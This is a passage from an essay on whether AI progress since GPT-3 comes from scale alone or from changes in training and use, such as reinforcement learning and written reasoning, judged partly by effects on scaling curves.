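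In 2020, GPT-3 was a transformer that developers had trained only to predict text, and people mostly used it without asking for written reasoning. If "the same architecture" means that whole arrangement, nobody has shown that scale is enough, and many of the gains since then came from changing how developers train models and how people run them. If it means only layers of units, attention and backpropagation, it has survived every change so far, at least in the models whose designs are public. A critic who said in 2020 that predicting text wouldn't be enough could therefore claim to have been right, as could a defender who said that nobody would have to abandon layers.

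A stricter rule would count a change as new structure only if it makes the scaling curve steeper. The transformer would then count as new compared with the LSTM, while most changes to it since 2017 would count as refinements. Scaling curves are a good way to compare designs for predicting text, but this rule would exclude reinforcement learning, which hardly affects the loss, and written reasoning. These are two of the changes that seem to have helped most since 2024. According to one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, switching to reasoning models helps about as much as using ten times as much computing in the first stage of training.
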